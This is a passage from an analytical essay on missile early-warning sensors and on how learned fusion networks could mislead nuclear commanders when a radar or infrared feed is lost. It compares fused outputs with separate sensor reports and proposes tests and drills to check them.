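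Crews also report by voice. The crew that first detects a missile opens a telephone conference, gives its call sign twice, and states whether there has been one launch or several, the nearest country and, if required, the areas at risk. It then asks each listener to acknowledge. If one doesn't answer, the crew says "Nothing Heard" and moves on, and someone normally tries to reach the missing listener on another line. According to the instruction, crews should expect no response from some users, particularly in real events.

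If the data lines or the computers at the warning centre fail, sensor crews read out their detections in a fixed format, a procedure called voice tell. If both main ground sites that process satellite data fail completely, a backup operation takes over, with its own rules for releasing reports and reading them aloud. The public version of the instruction leaves out how this works. According to a U.S. Air Force publication, mobile ground stations can keep processing satellite data in a nuclear environment for a classified length of time.

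If a radar's data line failed but its crew could still telephone, officers would learn what the radar had detected. A fusion network's estimate would be out of date unless somebody typed in the crew's reports.

A sensor's own crew can also cut off its data. If a fault makes a system send false reports, the instruction requires the crew to cancel them and, if necessary, shut off the system's outgoing messages until they fix the fault. The shutoff protects users from false data but leaves them without real data from that system. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves time but makes a mistaken release easier.

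### Losses in crises and wars

Coverage losses cluster in crises and wars, and the people who depend on the sensors often cannot tell the cause for minutes or hours. The five cases support this finding to different degrees:

| Loss | Crisis or war at the time | Did it cause the loss? | When the cause became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1961 | Four weeks after American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin | No | Within minutes |
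| Northern radars, 1967 | Two weeks before the Six-Day War | No | Within hours |
| Russian satellites, 2014–2015 | Fighting in eastern Ukraine | No | Russia knew; the public learned later |
| Armavir and Orsk, 2024 | War in Ukraine | Yes | Within days |
| Qatar, 2026 | War with Iran | Yes | The same day, but not the extent of the damage |

Three of the five losses would probably have happened in a calmer year. Crises were common enough during the Cold War that a random fault had a fair chance of coinciding with one, and historians are more likely to write about a fault that made officers think of war. Routine failures are less well documented. Few people outside Strategic Command noticed two burst water pipes at its headquarters, in December 2010 and January 2011, which Hayes says caused significant outages and displaced staff for several days.

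The evidence for clustering is stronger for losses of several radars at once. Maintenance and worn parts usually take out one radar at a time, and operators can stagger the work. In 2026, Iran attacked warning and missile-defence radars in at least four countries within the first week. An estimate of how often sensors fail together based only on peacetime records would have been far too low for that week.

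People who could see only that data was missing took longest to find the cause. In 1961 and 1967, information from outside the warning data revealed the cause. The operators of the Qatari radar must have known within minutes that a drone had hit it, but a distant user of its data would at first have known only that some of the tracks had stopped.

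## What these behaviours would mean in a nuclear crisis

Commanders could encounter these errors only if a nuclear-armed state fed its infrared and radar data into a learned model. American officials and analysts of Chinese military writing describe plans and studies of this kind, but none describes a learned fusion model in service.

### What is public about learned models in warning

The United States has automated parts of missile warning for decades. *On the Precipice*, by the space-policy specialist Peter Hays (2026), describes how software was already picking missile plumes out of the infrared background by the 1970s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing systems semi-automated.

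Hays reported in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use machine learning to speed up human decisions. He promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. His successor, Correll, has also said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions. He said the country is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

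In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted the new FORGE data-processing software for its infrared warning satellites. Space Systems Command expects FORGE to support the round-the-clock "no-fail" mission by early 2027. FORGE serves infrared sensors but not radar. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that a Pentagon request for proposals from September 2026 asks companies for AI that fuses satellite imagery, radar feeds, video and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. The article lists requirements for speed, data volume and accuracy, but none for performance when a feed is missing.

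Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times that no country has given AI the launch button, but that AI systems now shape the information on which a launch decision would rest. Al Bayan reported his remark in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic summary of the Times's review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Reiner names no system in the remark as reported there, so he could be referring to anything from image analysis to missile warning.

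The evidence on China comes from research papers. The Jamestown Foundation describes a study by staff of a missile test complex in Xinjiang that tried to speed up missile detection by fusing data from several sensors. Two other studies, from 2017 and 2018, used AI-assisted models to merge a missile's measured characteristics into one output. Jamestown could not tell with high confidence whether China requires two sensor types to agree before it would use nuclear weapons. It also cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike their American counterparts.

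China also seems to be giving itself less time to decide whether to launch. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese shift towards launching on warning, which means firing before the attacker's warheads land. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that Chinese researchers fear American AI could find and strike their missiles. In a study this year, two Chinese military institutes also warned that algorithms could amplify false data during a crisis, according to Al Bayan.

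Russia's use of machine learning in missile warning remains an open question, and none of this is evidence about it. Its best-known automated system, the Soviet-built Perimeter, is a fixed command procedure, not a learned warning model. Former Soviet officers have described how it works. Once leaders switch it on in a crisis, sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's soil. If they detect explosions and the links to the General Staff are dead, a duty crew in a bunker can order a launch. Perimeter is therefore designed to use a missing signal as evidence.

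### An attack hidden by a lost sensor

The measured errors could misinform a commander in three ways. Each scenario assumes that a generic warning network makes an error researchers have found in driving, medical or image-question models, and uses the invented probabilities from the worked example.

Suppose missiles are launched from a distant site while the software is recording a lost radar's input as zeros. The infrared sensor raises an alarm, but the network outputs 0.1 percent instead of 1 or 17 percent. If the alert threshold is 0.5 percent, the commander receives no alert.

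A display with a separate channel for each sensor would have shown an infrared alarm beside radar data marked as missing. The officer still wouldn't have known why the radar data was missing, but would have known that the alarm hadn't been checked against radar.

A large attack can make this error worse, because a working radar would be less likely to miss every missile. Suppose the satellites report 100 missiles, and a false report of that size is ten thousand times rarer than an ordinary false alarm. The infrared data alone would then support a 99 percent probability of attack. If a working radar with all those missiles in view would detect at least one of them 999 times in 1,000, its silence would cut the odds of an attack a thousandfold. A network that treats a lost radar as a working one that detected nothing would then output a probability of about 9 percent.

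Losing the infrared data causes harm earlier, because no software can recover the warning time lost before the missiles rise above the radar's horizon. With zeros in place of the satellite data, the network behaves as if the satellites had watched the launch areas and detected nothing. When a radar picks up the missiles, the network discounts the track from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This discount is sensible when the satellites are working, because a track with no earlier plume may well be a falling rocket body. With separate channels, the officer would see a radar track and a dead satellite feed, and would know not to count the lack of a plume against the track.

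The central step is that a network treats a blank input as proof that nothing is there. Experimenters have measured this in detectors for cars and pedestrians. It is an inference that a warning network would have trained only on working sensors, that its software would replace missing data with zeros, and that the officers would have no other view of the data. Careful developers would train the network for lost sensors, which would prevent the error when a sensor stops sending data entirely. The error could still occur when a feed freezes and the software counts it as present.

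A crisis also makes it harder to judge why the sensor stopped reporting. During the Cold War, countries had little reason to attack warning sensors in a conventional war, because an attack wouldn't have helped them win and would have signalled a nuclear strike. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* argues that the separation between conventional and nuclear sensors has eroded, because the same networked sensors now support both kinds of war. The strikes on warning radars in Russia and Qatar fit that argument.

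### One report that looks like two

The same loss of radar causes the opposite error if a generator trained on missile tests fills in the missing data. The generator adds a made-up radar track to a false infrared alarm, and the network outputs 91 percent instead of 1 percent.

The commander would see what looks like confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physics. In the American procedure that Hays describes, officers first hold a conference to assess the warning data, then move to a missile attack conference as the indications become stronger. An apparent match between infrared and radar would move them to the second conference. If the infrared and radar channels were displayed separately, the commander would see the infrared alarm and no radar report, provided that the generated track did not appear in the radar channel.

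A crude generator might produce a radar track as soon as the plume appeared, while the missile was still below the radar's horizon, and the timing would show that the track was generated. But a generator trained on paired infrared and radar recordings would also learn the usual delay between plume and track, so its track would appear when a real one would.

If the infrared feed is lost, the generator has to invent data for a launch that should already have happened. Suppose a radar picks up a falling rocket body, as at Mount Hebo in 1979. A generator that works backwards from the track to a plausible plume would remove the clue that no satellite recorded a launch, and the network would again output 91 percent. The recorded satellite feed would still have a gap at the time of the supposed launch, which an officer with access to the recording could find in seconds.

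No experiment is needed to show that a signal computed from infrared data can't confirm that data. Researchers have also measured generators that add false features, such as tumours in images of healthy brains. The inferred step is that engineers would put a generator into a warning system and count its output as a report. They would have a motive, since Hays describes plans for AI-driven fusion that would keep coverage continuous even under attack, deception or degraded communications. Software can do that by passing a target to another sensor that can detect it or by filling in the missing data, and the two would look the same on a fused display.

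### A two-sensor rule that needs only one sensor

The last path doesn't require any error inside the network. Suppose the developers do nearly everything right, training with sensors removed at random and giving the network a modality mask. Real attacks are too rare to learn from, so they add simulated ones until the training data contain one attack for every ten quiet periods. To make the network follow the two-sensor rule, they then look for a threshold that its output crosses only when both sensors report.

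| Infrared | Radar | Network's estimate | Above a 95% threshold? | Correct estimate when attacks are as rare as in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports | 99.999% | Yes | 91% |
| Reports | Silent | 91% | No | 0.1% |
| Reports | Missing | 99% | Yes | 1% |

When both sensors work, a 95 percent threshold gives exactly the same results as the rule that both must detect an attack, so the model passes every test on complete data. A missing radar is weaker evidence against an attack than a working radar that detects nothing. After an infrared alarm, the model's estimate of the probability of an attack without radar data is therefore higher than if the radar had detected nothing, but lower than if it had detected an attack. This estimate is above the threshold, so when the radar is missing, an infrared alarm alone is enough for the model to report an attack.

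In the example, each sensor raises a false alarm in about one period in 1,100. If a period is a day, both sensors raise one on the same day about once every 3,400 years. While the radar is missing, a false alarm crosses the threshold about once every three years.

During an alarm, the commander would see a confidence above 99 percent with or without the radar. There would also be little warning beforehand, because on a quiet day the network's confidence that there is no attack would fall only from 99.9 to 99.0 percent when the radar dropped out. Separate radar and infrared channels would show the commander that only one sensor had reported an attack, when the rule requires two.

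By the same arithmetic, a single radar track passes as a confirmed attack when the infrared input is lost. The track of a falling rocket body would be enough. This case is worse for the people involved because radar tracks arrive later in a missile's flight, leaving less time to find the mistake.

In experiments, a network's confidence often holds steady or rises when it loses an input. The share of simulated attacks and the 95 percent threshold are invented. Developers could avoid the problem by rescaling the network's output to realistic odds, or by raising the threshold to 99.5 percent. But they would have to test with a sensor missing to learn that they needed to make either change.

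In a grave enough crisis, an officer might believe that the odds of an attack were already one to ten. Given those odds, the correct estimate of the probability of an attack after a single infrared alarm would be 99 percent, and a two-sensor rule would look needlessly strict. The rule exists partly because nobody can check a belief like that. It sets what counts as enough evidence regardless of what the officer believes about the odds, which a probability threshold can't do.

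### The case for learned fusion

Fixed rules also fail when a sensor is lost. In the worked example, a rule that requires both reports confirms 81 percent of attacks when both sensors work, but none when the radar is missing. Officers then have to either wait for a report that can't arrive or waive the rule and act on one sensor. These are the same outcomes as in the first and last paths, but they come about through officers' decisions rather than a model's output.

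Radar coverage is also partial in normal times. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays reports that this has left the country more exposed to missiles from the south. Radar may therefore be unable to confirm an infrared alarm from that direction. A network given the radar coverage in each direction could weigh each alarm accordingly, but a single radar rating for the whole threat area would not show these differences.

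People do this kind of reasoning badly. In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave a similar problem to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if one person in 1,000 has it and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. The answer is about 2 percent. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and 27 answered 95 percent. A warning officer would face the same problem with less time. Hays estimates that there would be 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for a submarine-launched or regional one.

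Supporters can add that training for sensor loss has worked in detectors used for driving. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and leave more time for more people to confer. Some Chinese analysts hope for the same, according to Jamestown.

This is a strong case for calculation, but much of it doesn't support using a learned network. The doctors needed Bayes' rule, and so would an officer with an infrared alarm and no radar. A short program could multiply the odds from each sensor's separate report, adjust for coverage in each direction, and show each factor beside the result. Some of its numbers would be guesses, but officers could see them.

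A learned network adds the ability to use signals too weak to count on their own, which would help most with a small or distant launch. This benefit seems real in principle, but it is also the hardest part to test.

 And the doctors are an imperfect comparison, because warning crews rehearse for false alarms and can ask one another.

### The case for separate reports

Engineers cannot validate a network on events that almost never happen. To be 95 percent sure that it would falsely confirm an attack less than once in a million days, they would need, by a standard statistical rule, about three million days (roughly 8,200 years) without a single false confirmation. Simulating those days would be faster but would provide weaker evidence.

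Supporters of fusion can reply that the two-sensor rule has never passed such a test either. Its low false-alarm rate is calculated by assuming that the sensors' errors are unrelated, and a rule applied only to the combined data would not have protected against the computer faults of 1979 and 1980.

The reply is fair, but engineers can check separate sensors more thoroughly than a fusion network. Each sensor's false alarms are common enough to count separately, and engineers can trace the wiring to look for shared parts. A fusion network's response to the two sensors depends on thousands or millions of shared weights, so engineers can't test each half separately and rely on the combined results.

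Separate sensor reports also show when a sensor's input has been lost. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, argues that warning data are usually vague and incomplete, and that staff will hardly have time to check the system's assessment, so they can only believe it. It contrasts this with Petrov, who doubted the 1983 alarm partly because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack. His reasons came from outside the data, and a single figure of 91 percent would have given him less to compare them with.

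People have misread separate reports too. In 1961, officers inferred an attack when several communication lines had gone dead. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Hays cites the case as a warning about haste and automation, but the ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members under pressure reported that it was descending.

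With separate displays, somebody also has to reconcile what they show. Hayes thinks American warning centres probably use "walkers", officers who move between consoles to compare reports and spot discrepancies. This takes time that a fused figure would save.

Any system, with or without machine learning, also has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. The 2011 American instruction states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated", only adjusted. It accepts more false reports when warning troops of short-range missiles, where a false alarm sends people to shelter and a late one can kill them, but requires unambiguous reports for strategic warning. In a learned network, the training data and threshold set this balance, and commanders can't easily see it. If developers worry mainly about missed attacks, the main concern in those 904 Chinese writings, they will tend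 to choose settings that are more likely to produce the second and third errors, in which one report passes for two.

Both sides could keep their main point if officers received the separate reports and the fused figure, with the formal rule applied only to the separate reports. However, Jamestown suggests that operators short of time may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict even when separate assessments exist. If they do, the separate channels will offer no protection, however well engineers design them.

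### Conditions that tests could check

Much of this dispute is about facts that a warning command could establish in peacetime.

The display should show every fused figure beside the state of each sensor for the direction of the reported attack. It should use separate marks for degraded data and for missiles that would still be below the radar's horizon. Testers could cut one feed without notice, freeze another on an old frame, and measure how long the display takes to change. The 2011 instruction gives crews two minutes to report an outage, which would be slow here because a submarine-launched missile may leave only a few minutes in total.

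Each sensor type also needs its own output. Jamestown lists separate assessments for each type among the signs that would suggest China keeps a two-sensor safeguard, along with evidence that fused results are only advisory. It finds few such signs in Chinese military writing. An engineer with access to the software could test whether the outputs are independent by rerunning the system with the same recorded radar data and different infrared data. If the radar output changes at all, the two reports aren't independent. The same test would expose a generated track, because it depends only on the infrared data.

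Calibration needs checking for each mask. The best number to check is how much the sensor readings multiply the odds of an attack, because, unlike the probability of attack, it doesn't depend on how common the testers assume attacks to be. In the worked example, an infrared alarm with the radar missing should multiply the odds by 1,000, but the network that treats the lost radar as silent multiplies them by only 100. Testers can find the network's figure by dividing its output odds by the odds of an attack in its training data, and can get the correct figure from an infrared-only model.

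Testers could take a year or two of recorded false alarms from satellites, delete the radar data, and run the network on the rest, so they needn't wait for false alarms that occur while a radar is down. The attacks would still have to be simulated.

The last condition concerns people, and could be tested in drills where a sensor drops out without warning, sometimes before a simulated attack and sometimes before a false alarm. Some crews would have only the fused figure, some only the separate reports, and some both. The drills would record whether and how quickly crews noticed the loss, and what they recommended. If crews with both displays did no better than crews with only the fused figure, that would support Jamestown's worry, and the formal rule would need to be enforced in a way that doesn't depend on anyone looking at the second display. If crews with only the separate reports did worst,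 the case for fusion would be much stronger than it is now.

Drills should also remove sensors one after another. The 2011 instruction requires the parts of the system that must last through a nuclear war to degrade in a "predictable and graceful" way. A plot of errors against the number of lost sensors would show whether a fusion network degrades this way. A sudden jump in errors at the loss of one radar would be a reason to keep the network out of service, even if its average score were excellent.

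Such drills carry the risk that simulated data will be mistaken for a real attack. American crews begin the voice report of a practice launch by saying "exercise" three times, but simulated sensor data has no such spoken label, and in November 1979 a stream of it reached the live warning computer. Tests of a fusion network would have to run on equipment with no connection to the command posts.
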